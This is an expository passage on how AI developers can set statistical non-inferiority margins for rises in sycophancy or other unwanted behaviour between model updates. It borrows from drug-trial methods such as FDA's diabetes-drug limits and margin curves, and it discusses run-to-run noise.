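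### The margin from a preserved fraction

Suppose the unmitigated model gave sycophantic answers to 14% of the 4,000 prompts, against the incumbent's 5%. The mitigation's effect is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7.7 to 10.3, so M1 is 7.7 points. Preserving half of this, as cardiovascular trials usually do, gives

$$M_2 = (1 - 0.5) \times 7.7 \approx 3.9 \text{ points}$$

A candidate with a true sycophancy rate just under 8.9% would be within the margin, although it would flatter users almost 80% more often than the incumbent. In a test with 4,000 prompts per model, a candidate could give about 310 sycophantic answers, against the incumbent's 200, and still pass. The candidate in the running example, with 224, would pass easily. (Working with ratios, as FDA did for warfarin, gives a somewhat stricter limit of about 7.7%.)

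The calculation is sound, and a candidate that passes has kept at least half of the mitigation's measured effect. But users see only the incumbent, never the unmitigated model, so the update may still bring them a large rise in flattery.

The margin also responds to the wrong things, as the next table shows for other invented rates, again with 4,000 prompts per model.

| Unmitigated model | Incumbent | M1 | Margin preserving half | Highest rate within the margin |
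|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5% | 7.7 points | 3.9 points | 8.9% |
| 20% | 5% | 13.6 points | 6.8 points | 11.8% |
| 6% | 5% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | 5.0% |
| 14% | 2% | 10.8 points | 5.4 points | 7.4% |

In the first three rows, the incumbent is equally sycophantic, but the margin ranges from zero to 6.8 points because it depends on a model that nobody outside the company has used. The margin is widest for a developer whose early training produces a very sycophantic model that later training corrects. A developer whose model was never very sycophantic gets no margin and has to prove an improvement with every update. In the last row, better mitigation has lowered the incumbent's rate to 2%, yet the margin is wider than in the first row and would let the rate nearly quadruple in one update.

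The margin fails because a large effect over placebo does not make a large loss acceptable, as the European Medicines Agency warns. The 9-point effect shows that the mitigation accomplished a lot, but not that users should accept losing 3.9 points of it.

A developer could make the margin stricter by preserving more of the effect. Preserving 87% would reduce it to 1 point. But the only apparent reason to choose 87% is that the developer already considers 1 point acceptable, in which case the margin doesn't depend on the unmitigated model at all. Drug sponsors have a practical reason to preserve only half, since preserving more would require larger trials. Developers don't share this reason, because a 3.9-point margin needs only about 670 prompts per model for 90% power, and they can usually run many more.

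### Sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document on the model's safety tests, includes figures that look like a real version of this example. It lists a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded it. If these were shares of 4,000 responses, M1 would be about 8.0 points and a margin preserving half would be about 4.0.

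They cannot support that calculation. OpenAI describes the result only as a score for which lower is better, so 0.052 could mean that 5.2% of responses were sycophantic or that the average response was very slightly sycophantic. OpenAI reports neither the number of prompts nor a confidence interval, and without an interval we cannot derive a cautious estimate to use as M1. The two models compared are also successive models, which differ in much more than sycophancy training. OpenAI had already taken steps to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy after the April 2025 update, so GPT-4o is not a baseline without mitigation.

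In early A/B tests in live use, OpenAI also found that the prevalence of sycophancy in a random sample of responses was 69% lower with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI does not give the GPT-4o rates, so these relative reductions could imply very different values of M1. For example, a 69% reduction is about 7 percentage points from a starting rate of 10%, but about 0.7 points from a starting rate of 1%.

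The apparent reduction in hallucination from one model to the next depends heavily on the prompts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the hallucination rate without web access was 46% for OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 and 40% for its successor gpt-5-thinking, a relative drop of about 13%. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing enabled, the share of factual claims containing errors fell by 65%. On benchmarks of open-ended questions, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. A developer who wanted to preserve half the improvement would first have to decide which of these improvements to use.

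A later comparison, in an addendum to the system card, comes closer to isolating one mitigation. OpenAI compares the August 15, 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an October 3 update, launched after work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior in sensitive conversations. The work concerned users in distress, not sycophancy in general. OpenAI had also considered the earlier version fit to release, so it is a poor substitute for a placebo. Once the October version becomes the baseline, a margin that preserves half of the improvement would let the next update lose the other half.

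### Safety margins in drug trials

Regulators' method for side effects fits sycophancy better. In what the European Medicines Agency calls a *non-inferior safety* comparison, researchers compare a new drug with another drug, placebo or no treatment to show that it does not raise the risk of some harm too much. They still use a non-inferiority test, but the margin comes from a clinical judgment about how much extra risk is acceptable. If the trial has a placebo group, the drug is compared with it, as a new model is compared with the incumbent, but the placebo group does not determine the size of the margin.

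FDA's rules for diabetes drugs are a numerical example. FDA approves these drugs because they lower blood sugar, but by 2008 there was evidence that some of them might damage the heart. FDA (2018) describes the findings that raised concern. In pooled trials of muraglitazar, 1.47% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, against 0.67% of those on placebo or another diabetes drug. An analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone suggested that it increased heart attacks by 43%. The usual trials were too small and too short to settle such questions. When FDA reviewed three other diabetes drugs around that time, it found only 40, 38 and 18 relevant cardiovascular events in their entire development programs.

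FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance for companies developing diabetes drugs, set two limits on the *risk ratio*, the rate of major cardiovascular events on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8, which rules out an 80% increase in risk. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, and the drug's benefits otherwise justified approval, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, another trial was generally unnecessary.

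FDA published no calculation behind either number. The lower limit is close to the advice of its expert panel, since most members had considered an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable. The higher limit probably reflects what companies could manage before approval. In slides published with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018), FDA's Lisa Yanoff shows how quickly the required trial grows as the limit tightens. Her figures assume that 3% of patients have an event each year and aim for 90% power. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.)

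| Risk ratio to rule out | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Highest observed ratio that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 2,933 | 1.32 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 8,533 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

For two groups of equal size and a drug that does not change the risk, a standard approximation reproduces her event counts almost exactly:

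$$\text{events} = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{(\ln m)^2}$$

where $m$ is the ratio to rule out. Only the number of events matters, so a trial can be smaller if it enrolls patients at high risk, as FDA recommended. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide designed to rule out a ratio of 1.8 before approval, enrolled 3,297 patients, most of whom already had cardiovascular disease. SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of saxagliptin, enrolled 16,492 and recorded 1,222 events.

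FDA did not treat the 1.8 limit as sufficient by itself. It warned that an observed ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8, because the data would show a real increase in risk. Such a drug would pass an ordinary non-inferiority test. For a serious harm, FDA also wanted to consider the best estimate and whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

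A developer might want a wider sycophancy margin for an update expected to write better code. The European Medicines Agency rejects the equivalent argument for drugs. A sponsor may not widen the margin in advance because it assumes the drug has another advantage, but regulators can count a proven advantage when they weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

In the running example, the candidate's sycophancy rate is 1.12 times the incumbent's, with an interval from about 0.93 to 1.35. Under FDA's two limits, the developer could release the candidate but would have to keep testing it until the results ruled out a 30% increase. A staged rule like this may suit language models better than drugs, because a developer can release a model to a small share of users first and withdraw it within days. But FDA's numbers do not transfer to language models. A ratio of 1.8 would allow a sycophancy rate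 of 9.0%, about the same as the placebo method allows, and FDA accepted that ratio only as a temporary limit for drugs that patients needed. The developer would still have to explain how much extra sycophancy is acceptable, just as FDA's panel had to form a view on extra heart attacks.

Ten years later, in October 2018, the panel's successors could not agree on that view. By then, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. According to FDA, none showed an excess of major cardiovascular events, and some showed a reduction. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record no consensus on the 1.8 and 1.3 limits. Most members wanted to replace the two-step approach, and many favored a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. The panel voted only 10 to 9 to keep requiring evidence against an unacceptable increase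 in cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, including those with no sign of a problem, though some who voted no objected to the wording of the question.

The trials also found harms that the limits did not cover. Patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure more often, although they had no more of the events the trial was designed to count. Taylor and Leslie, in *Cardiovascular outcome trials of diabetes drugs*, also list bone fractures and amputations among the unexpected problems. They doubt that new diabetes drugs are likely to raise cardiovascular risk, but think the large trials are worthwhile, partly because such trials could uncover uncommon side effects that take time to develop. A developer that tests an update only against a sycophancy margin could likewise miss an increase in some other unwanted behavior.

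In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 rules and proposed minimum amounts of data instead, in its draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). Under the draft, companies should collect at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the new drug in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two years. They should also include minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with kidney or cardiovascular disease. The draft contains no general limit on the risk ratio. If a particular concern arises before approval, a company may still have to collect enough events to rule out "a meaningful degree of risk", which the draft does not quantify.

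## Absolute and relative margins

The FDA expressed its limits for diabetes drugs as ratios, 1.8 and 1.3, but its limit for reteplase as a rise of 1.05 percentage points in mortality. A developer who will let sycophancy rise from 5% to at most 6% can likewise write the limit as an absolute margin of 1 percentage point or a relative margin of 1.2. The two rules are identical at an incumbent rate of 5% but very different at 0.1% or 20%, so a developer who wants one rule for many behaviors must choose a scale.

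### Four scales for the same limit

Write $p_I$ for the incumbent's true rate and $L$ for the limit that the candidate's true rate must stay below. The margin is a constant on one of four scales:

$$\text{difference: } L = p_I + m \qquad\qquad \text{ratio: } L = r\,p_I$$

$$\text{odds ratio: } \frac{L}{1-L} = \theta\,\frac{p_I}{1-p_I} \qquad\qquad \text{arcsine difference: } \arcsin\sqrt{L} = \arcsin\sqrt{p_I} + a$$

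In the trial literature, the first two are called the risk difference and the risk ratio. The *odds* of a behavior are its rate divided by the rate of responses without it, so a 5% rate has odds of 5 to 95. The *arcsine difference* is the difference between the angles whose sines are the square roots of the two rates. It has no everyday meaning, but its sampling error is almost the same at every rate, so it is convenient for planning tests.

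To convert a margin, the developer picks an incumbent rate, works out $L$ on one scale and solves for the constant on another. For the odds ratio, Azzolina, Bressan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales*, give the formula

$$\theta = \frac{(p_I+m)/(1-p_I-m)}{p_I/(1-p_I)}$$

With $p_I$ = 5% and $m$ = 1 point, the odds ratio is 0.0638/0.0526, or about 1.21. The table shows what each scale allows at other rates when its constant is set to allow a rise from 5% to 6%.

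| Scale | Constant | Limit at 0.1% | Limit at 5% | Limit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 point | 1.1% | 6% | 21% |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 0.12% | 6% | 24% |
| Odds ratio | 1.21 | 0.12% | 6% | 23.3% |
| Arcsine difference | 0.022 | 0.29% | 6% | 21.8% |

For a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of responses, a 1-point margin allows the rate to rise elevenfold, to 1.1%, while a ratio of 1.2 allows one extra case per 5,000 responses. At a 20% rate, the ratio is the looser rule because it allows four extra cases per 100 responses, while the 1-point margin allows one.

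Azzolina and colleagues apply the conversion to a trial in infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The trial compared a gentler form of breathing support with standard ventilation and allowed the intubation rate to be up to 15 percentage points higher. If 10% of infants on standard ventilation needed intubation, the margin would allow 25%, an odds ratio of 3. At the observed rate of 29%, it would allow 44%, an odds ratio of 1.92. They also invert the margin to get the *number needed to harm*, the number of patients treated for each extra bad outcome. Here it is 1/0.15, or about seven infants for each extra intubation. They advise setting the margin on one scale and reporting its equivalents on the others.

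Odds ratios are easy to misread, though. Azzolina and colleagues suggest telling families that the margin allows a 90% increase in the risk of intubation, but a rise from 29% to 44% increases the risk by 52% and the odds by about 90%. For behaviors with rates of a few percent or less, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the rates, so it adds little and could confuse readers.

### How the scale changes the test

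The scale also affects how much testing a limit requires, even at the rate where all the scales give the same limit. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) calculates sample sizes for a trial that allows a 5% event rate to rise to at most 10%. For 90% power, the trial needs 400 patients per group on the difference scale, 568 on the arcsine scale and 832 on the ratio scale.

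Li, Quartagno and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, compare the sample-size formulas directly. Applied to unwanted events, their comparison gives

$$\frac{n_{\text{ratio}}}{n_{\text{difference}}} = \left(\frac{m/p_I}{\ln(1+m/p_I)}\right)^2$$

When the margin equals the incumbent's rate, as in the 5%-to-10% case, this factor is $1/0.693^2$, or about 2.1. It is smaller for smaller margins. Allowing a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 12,000 prompts per model on the ratio scale, compared with the basic formula's 10,000 for the difference.

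The same data can also pass on one scale and fail on the other. For an incumbent at exactly 5%, a difference of 1.65 points and a ratio of 1.33 both put the limit at 6.65%. In the running example, the interval for the difference ends at about 1.58 points and the interval for the ratio at about 1.35, so the candidate passes the absolute test and fails the relative one. The results can differ because the incumbent's true rate may be below the measured 5%, in which case a ratio of 1.33 allows a rise of less than 1.65 points.

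Setting a relative margin also requires choosing between the ratio of failures and the ratio of successes. Li and colleagues give the example of INES, a fertility trial that expected 40% of couples to have a single-baby pregnancy and would accept 27.5% on the new treatment. Ruling out a loss that large required 190 patients per group on the difference scale, 133 on the ratio of successes (27.5/40) and 235 on the ratio of failures (72.5/60). In the results, one of the two new treatments had a success rate of 43%, against 47% for the established one. It met the margin on the ratio of successes and on the odds ratio, but missed it on the difference and on the ratio of failures.

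For a language model, the choice between an absolute and a relative margin affects what the margin allows more than it affects the number of prompts needed. If *acceptable* answers drop from 95% to 94%, the ratio is 0.989. A margin that allowed the same ratio at every baseline would let a 0.1% sycophancy rate rise to about 1.15% and a 20% rate to about 20.8%, almost the same as an absolute margin of 1 point. A developer who promises to stay "within about 1% of the previous model" has therefore set something close to an absolute margin, even if the wording suggests a relative one. From here on, a relative margin means a ratio of unwanted-behavior rates.

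Trial designers mostly set the margin as a difference. Li and colleagues found 24 non-inferiority trials with yes-or-no outcomes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2016 to 2019. Of these, 16 used a difference, six an odds ratio and two a ratio.

### OVIVA, ISAR-SAFE and the margin curve

In two trials, the established treatment's event rate turned out far from the planners' forecast. OVIVA tested whether patients with bone and joint infections could take antibiotics by mouth instead of into a vein. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients, based on pilot data from one hospital. They would accept up to 10% on oral treatment, because it avoids complications from the intravenous line and lets patients go home sooner. The failure rate across 29 centers was 12.5% in the two groups combined.

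The original plan did not specify what to accept in that case. Keeping the 5-point difference would have put the limit at 17.5%, and keeping the ratio of 2 would have put it at 25%. The investigators chose 20%, a margin of 7.5 points, which *Cost-effectiveness of oral versus intravenous antibiotics (OVIVA)* also gives as the trial's margin. Keeping the 5-point margin would also have required a larger trial, because 90% power takes about 920 patients per group at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 400 at 5%.

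ISAR-SAFE erred in the other direction. It compared 6 with 12 months of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel after patients received a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. The main outcome combined death, heart attack, stroke, clotting in the stent and major bleeding. Schulz-Schüpke, Byrne and colleagues report in *ISAR-SAFE* that they expected a rate of 10% and set the margin at 2 percentage points because they considered any relative increase above 20% clinically relevant. The observed rates were 1.5% with 6 months of treatment and 1.6% with 12. The upper limit for the difference was 0.5 points, so the shorter treatment easily met the margin. But a 2-point rise from 1.6% is a relative increase of 125%, far above the investigators' 20% threshold.

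Quartagno and colleagues, citing an earlier review, say the results were also consistent with a threefold increase in risk. That overstates the possible increase for the main outcome, where the trial's interval for the relative risk runs from 0.55 to 1.50. A threefold increase remained possible only for rare components such as definite stent thrombosis (clotting in the stent), which affected five patients in one group and three in the other and has an interval from 0.40 to 6.96. The trial's investigators drew no firm conclusion from meeting the margin. They calculated that testing the original 20% relative limit at the observed event rate would have required more than 40,000 patients. They had planned for 6,000 and stopped at 4,005, partly because recruitment was slow.

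Quartagno and colleagues conclude that a protocol should specify a margin for every possible control rate. They call this rule a non-inferiority frontier; here it is called a *margin curve*. The two simplest curves are a fixed difference and a fixed ratio, and most trials use one of them implicitly. Unlike the OVIVA investigators, a developer can measure the incumbent before the candidate exists, but it still needs a curve because rates differ between incumbents and between behaviors. Without one, a developer that set its margin as "6% instead of 5%" and then measured the incumbent at 12.5% could choose afterward whether to allow 13.5% (the same difference) or 15% (the same ratio).

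### The smooth curve of the D3 trial

D3 compares a two-drug treatment with the usual three drugs in children and adolescents whose HIV is under control. Its planners set a margin of 10 points and assumed that the virus would return in 12% of patients within 96 weeks, a figure they chose to be cautiously high. If the true rate were 1%, the margin would allow it to rise to 11%.

Quartagno, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*, describe how the trial's statisticians fixed this problem before any data came in. Working with clinicians, they set the margin at 10 points for control rates of 9% or more, 8 points at 5%, and 5 points at 1%. They joined these values with a line that is straight from 1% to 5% and then levels off gradually, becoming flat at 9%. The margin is 6.5 points at a control rate of 3% and 9.5 points at 7%.

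Suppose the virus returned in 2 of 166 patients on three drugs and 9 of 166 on two. The interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 8.0 points. The two-drug treatment would pass under the fixed 10-point margin, although the data show that it is worse. It would fail under the curve, which gives a margin of 5.2 points at the observed control rate of 1.2%.

Reading the margin off the curve at the observed control rate makes wrong passes more likely, because it uses the same data twice. If the control group does badly by chance, the gap between the groups shrinks and the margin widens, and both changes favor the new treatment. In simulations by Quartagno and colleagues (2020), changing an absolute margin this way raised the error rate from 2.5% to about 3.5% at most control rates, and to 4% or 5% at the lowest. The D3 statisticians compensate with a stricter test, using a 99% interval instead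 of a 95% one whenever the observed control rate is below 9%. By their calculations, the error rate is then between 2.5% and 3.1%, and power at the expected control rate of 12% falls only from 80% to about 79%.

They also tried a stepped curve, in which the margin jumps from 5 to 8 points when the control rate passes 5%. A stepped curve is easier to explain, but one or two chance events could change the margin by 3 points. They found no usable significance level that kept this curve's error rate under control.

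### The arcsine curve at low rates

In 2020, before D3, Quartagno and colleagues favored a curve that keeps the arcsine difference constant. Sampling error on that scale hardly depends on the rate, so a test planned for one control rate has about the same power at any other if the two treatments are equally good. The curve also lies between those for a constant difference and a constant ratio. In OVIVA it gave a limit of 19.5%, close to the 20% the investigators had judged appropriate.

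The arcsine curve is much less sensible at the low rates common for unwanted model behaviors. The next table shows three curves, each calibrated to allow a rise from 5% to 10%, as in OVIVA.

| Incumbent's rate | Limit with a 5-point difference | Limit with a ratio of 2 | Limit with the arcsine curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
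| 12.5% | 17.5% | 25% | 19.5% |

If the behavior were encouraging self-harm, an incumbent that did it in one of every 1,000 responses could be replaced by a candidate that did it in 16. Even if the incumbent never did it, a candidate that did it in almost 1% of responses could replace it.

The cause is visible in an approximation for low rates:

$$L \approx \left(\sqrt{p_I} + a\right)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L - p_I \approx 2a\sqrt{p_I} + a^2$$

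The first term shrinks only with the square root of the incumbent's rate, and the second does not shrink at all. Calibrating the curve more tightly lowers both terms but does not change the curve's shape. A curve that lets 5% rise only to 6% still lets 0.1% almost triple and 0.01% rise tenfold. This shape follows from the property that makes the curve appealing, since the standard error of a low rate also shrinks with the rate's square root. The arcsine margin is roughly the smallest regression that a test of a given size can rule out at each rate. It therefore depends on how much testing is possible, and its agreement with OVIVA's investigators at 12.5% is not a reason to trust it at 0.1%.

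D3's curve would not suit a rare, severe behavior either, because it lets 1% become 6%. The clinicians accepted that increase when the outcome was the virus returning. Quartagno and colleagues note that FDA's guidance on comparable HIV trials recommends a margin as small as 4 points when the expected rate is below 2%, which still lets the rate triple.

### How the choice of prompts changes a margin's meaning

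Every limit so far applies to a rate on a stated set of prompts. Testers often choose prompts likely to provoke the behavior, because a random sample of conversations might contain too few cases to measure the rate. The rate on such prompts can be many times the rate in actual use.

Suppose that all 4,000 prompts in the running example invite flattery, for instance by asking for praise of a weak business plan, and that one in ten prompts from real users is of this kind. On the other nine the incumbent flatters only 0.1% of the time. Its rate in use is then

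$$0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% = 0.59\%$$

A 1-point margin that looked modest on the test prompts would let this rate nearly triple, from 0.59% to 1.59%. The margin has to shrink along with the share of prompts that invite flattery. If the update changes behavior only on those prompts, a 1-point rise on the test set is a 0.1-point rise in use.

If flattery becomes 1.2 times as common on both kinds of prompt, it also becomes 1.2 times as common in use, whatever the mixture, so the ratio needs no conversion. But suppose the candidate flatters on 6% of the inviting prompts and 0.3% of the others. The ratio on the test set is still 1.2, while the rate in use rises from 0.59% to 0.87%, a ratio of almost 1.5. A developer who tests only on inviting prompts can't see this, because the extra flattery is on prompts outside the test.

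A relative margin relies on the ratio of the two models' rates being the same on the test prompts as in use, an assumption similar to the constancy assumption in drug trials. OpenAI's hallucination figures for GPT-5 give some reason to doubt this, because the relative improvement over the previous reasoning model was far larger on prompts typical of ChatGPT use than on SimpleQA. The measurements also differed in web access and in what they counted, so the prompts alone may not explain the gap. A developer can check the assumption more directly by also running both models on a sample of ordinary prompts. This takes far more prompts, but even a rough estimate of the ratio would reveal a large discrepancy.

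A badly chosen prompt set also affects the two kinds of margin differently. Padding the test with arithmetic questions, as in the earlier example, helped the candidate pass an absolute margin, but it makes a relative margin harder to pass. The estimated ratio stays at 1.12, while its interval widens from 0.93–1.35 to about 0.77–1.64 because there are only 50 and 56 cases instead of 200 and 224.

Prompts that provoke flattery too strongly have the opposite effect. If the incumbent flatters on 90% of them, a ratio of 1.2 puts the limit at 108%, which no candidate can exceed. The matching odds ratio of 1.21 puts it at 91.6%, so the odds ratio is the better relative measure at very high rates.

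### Which scale to use

The argument for an absolute margin is that a percentage point represents the same number of responses at any baseline rate. Rises from 5% to 10% and from 45% to 50% both add 50 cases per 1,000 responses. If each case does about the same harm, the two regressions are equally bad. Quartagno and colleagues accept this for an investigator who cares only about that outcome, but say many investigators would find the first rise more serious. Absolute margins also guard against alarm over large relative increases in tiny rates. If a behavior goes from one response in a million to three, its rate has tripled, but a developer might reasonably release the update anyway if the behavior is mild.

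Ratios are more likely than absolute differences to carry over from one setting to another, which for language models means from test prompts to real use. When they do, a relative margin has a strong advantage, because developers rarely measure unwanted behavior on anything like a random sample of conversations. A relative margin also tightens as the incumbent improves, whereas a margin set by the placebo method, which is based on a preserved fraction, widens. Under a ratio of 1.2, if the incumbent's sycophancy rate falls from 5% to 2%, the margin shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.4.

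A relative margin, however, allows a larger absolute increase when the incumbent's rate is already high, and these increases can compound when each update becomes the next baseline. It also requires many prompts at low rates. Ruling out a ratio of 1.2 at an incumbent rate of 0.1% takes about 630,000 prompts per model, and even a ratio of 2 takes about 44,000. If the incumbent shows no cases, the ratio is undefined.

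A relative margin seems the better default for sycophancy or hallucination rates of a few percent, measured on prompts chosen to provoke the behavior, with an absolute cap for high rates. An absolute margin is preferable when the prompts are a fair sample of actual use and the developer can say how much harm each extra case does.

### Writing the curve before the test

Quartagno and colleagues recommend choosing a few plausible control rates, agreeing on a margin for each, and joining these margins smoothly. In the running example, a developer might agree on margins of 0.2 points at an incumbent rate of 1%, 1 point at 5%, and 2 points at 10% or more. Setting the margin at 20% of the incumbent's rate or 2 points, whichever is smaller, fits all of these values.

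| Incumbent's rate | Margin | Limit | Prompts per model for a 90% chance that an equally good candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 0.12% | about 630,000 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 1.2% | about 63,000 |
| 5% | 1 point | 6% | about 12,000 |
| 20% | 2 points | 22% | about 8,400 |

The last column shows early on where the rule requires too many prompts to be practical. For a behavior that occurs 0.1% of the time, the developer can run the required prompts anyway, find ones that provoke the behavior more often, or openly accept a larger ratio.

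This rule avoids the double use of data. The candidate has to pass two tests, one against a ratio of 1.2 and one against a difference of 2 points, each with the usual 95% interval. A candidate whose true rate is at or beyond the curve is at or beyond at least one of these limits, and has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing that test. Azzolina and colleagues advise against formal tests on several scales, partly because of error control, but that concern applies when passing any one test is enough. Requiring a candidate to pass every test instead makes a good candidate somewhat less likely to pass. In the running example, the candidate passes the 2-point test but fails the ratio test, because the interval extends to 1.35, above the limit of 1.2.

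For a curve of some other shape, the developer can first measure the incumbent on a separate batch of prompts, read off the margin, and then run the comparison on fresh prompts. Trial statisticians cannot do this because they learn the control rate only at the end of the trial. The first measurement is still subject to chance, so a careful developer would read the curve at the lower end of the measurement's confidence interval. If 200 of 4,000 answers are sycophantic, the lower end is 4.3%, and a 20% margin becomes 0.86 percentage points. Whichever method it uses, the developer can simulate the procedure beforehand with candidates whose true regression exactly equals the margin and count how often they pass.

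The written rule should also specify the prompt set and what happens when it changes. If testers replace a third of the prompts with ones more likely to provoke the behavior, the incumbent's measured rate might rise from 5% to 8% with no change in the model, and a 20% relative margin would widen from 1 percentage point to 1.6. The developer would then have to decide whether the old limit, the old ratio or neither still matches what it meant to tolerate.

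## Margins from run-to-run noise

The developer chose the margins on that curve, such as 1 point at an incumbent rate of 5%, by agreement. *Run-to-run noise*, the variation in a measured behavior rate when nothing has been intentionally changed, seems to offer a more objective basis for a margin. If a model's sycophancy rate already varies by half a point between runs, a half-point change after an update is not unusual, and a developer might therefore allow it.

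### Five sources of noise

Noise enters a behavior rate at several stages, and each requires its own kind of repeat. A *seed*, in the last row, is the number that starts a random-number generator. In training, it can determine the order of the training examples.

| Source | What varies | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The model picks its words partly at random, so it may flatter on a prompt once and not the next time | Ask the same model the same prompts again |
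| Choice of prompts | Another 4,000 prompts would give a different rate | Calculate it from the differences between prompts |
| Grader | An automated or human grader may judge the same answer differently | Grade the same stored answers again |
| Serving system | Hardware, software and settings differ between requests | Repeat fixed prompts on different days with random sampling switched off |
| Training seed | The same recipe produces a different model each time | Train the recipe several times |

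*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the first two sources, which it calls prediction noise and data noise. Write $p_i$ for the chance that the model flatters on prompt $i$, and $p$ for the average over all prompts. The variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen prompt is then

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}_{\text{prediction noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{data noise}}$$

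Suppose that, for one prompt in ten, the incumbent in the running example flatters in half of its responses, and that it never flatters on the other prompts. Its rate is 5%, and the total variance of 0.0475 splits into 0.025 of prediction noise and 0.0225 of data noise. If the developer reran the same 4,000 prompts, the measured rate would vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If each run used a fresh set of 4,000 prompts, the standard deviation would be 0.34 points. Rerunning a fixed set therefore measures only the prediction noise, which is part of the uncertainty in the confidence interval.

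Prediction noise can be large for safety behavior. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work by Larsen in which changing the sampling seed and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) flipped a model's safety decision on an average of about a quarter of prompts.

Switching off random sampling does not make a hosted model fully repeatable. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, cite measurements in which ChatGPT wrote meaningfully different code for identical requests even at temperature zero. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, lists other causes: the provider may change the model, its settings may drift, or a tool the model uses may return different data. He recommends regularly sending a fixed set of prompts to detect such changes.

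Repeated runs can reveal random grading errors but not systematic ones. Xu and Wu scored the same answers in two ways on IFBench, a test of how well models follow precise instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5 under the strict scoring, but only 0.04 points worse under a looser scoring that forgives surface formatting. Both scorings are deterministic, so regrading the answers would have shown no noise, yet the choice of scoring determines whether the result counts as a regression. A consistently imperfect grader can also hide a regression. If it catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will shrink a true 1-point increase to 0.79 points every time.

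### How much retraining changes behavior

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measures the effect of the training seed with five fine-tuning runs for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on a benchmark of harmful answers. Some of that range is prediction noise, because the models sampled their answers at random.

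The developers of a small Turkish model, *ufakzeka-1* (2026), trained their released recipe with three seeds on identical data. The models failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on one release test. At the average failure rate of 20%, chance in the trials alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.8 failures. The actual standard deviation was 7.5, so most of the spread probably came from training. The models' deflection rates were 4.2%, 8.8% and 9.1%. The developers now train three seeds in every round and ignore one-point differences.

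Larger models also vary from run to run. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The seeds differed by up to 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests and by up to 8.0 points in how often the models refused harmless requests on one benchmark. Each figure is the largest gap from about 35 comparisons, so typical gaps were smaller.

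Noise also varies by behavior. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), results differed more between three runs of one fine-tuning setup for a 35-billion-parameter model than they did after any change to the data or recipe. But all three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A developer therefore can't use the noise measured for one behavior to set the margin for another.

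Most of these experiments use small models or light fine-tuning, with two to five runs each. They show that changing the random seed can shift a behavior rate by several points, but they are weak evidence about the size of the effect in a large commercial model.

### A margin from retraining noise

Suppose the developer in the running example trains the incumbent's recipe many times and finds that the sycophancy rate varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The difference between two independent runs has a larger standard deviation, because both vary:

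$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.57 \text{ points}$$

Doubling this gives a margin of about 1.1 points. About one retraining in 40 would raise the sycophancy rate over the previous run by more than that. The candidate in the running example would fail because the upper end of its interval is 1.6 points.

The 0.4 points should contain only the variation due to training. If the developer tests each run on its own set of 4,000 prompts, the measured rates also vary because of the prompts and answers, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points. The developer might therefore see a spread of 0.53 points and have to subtract the variances:

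$$\sqrt{0.53^2 - 0.34^2} \approx 0.4 \text{ points}$$

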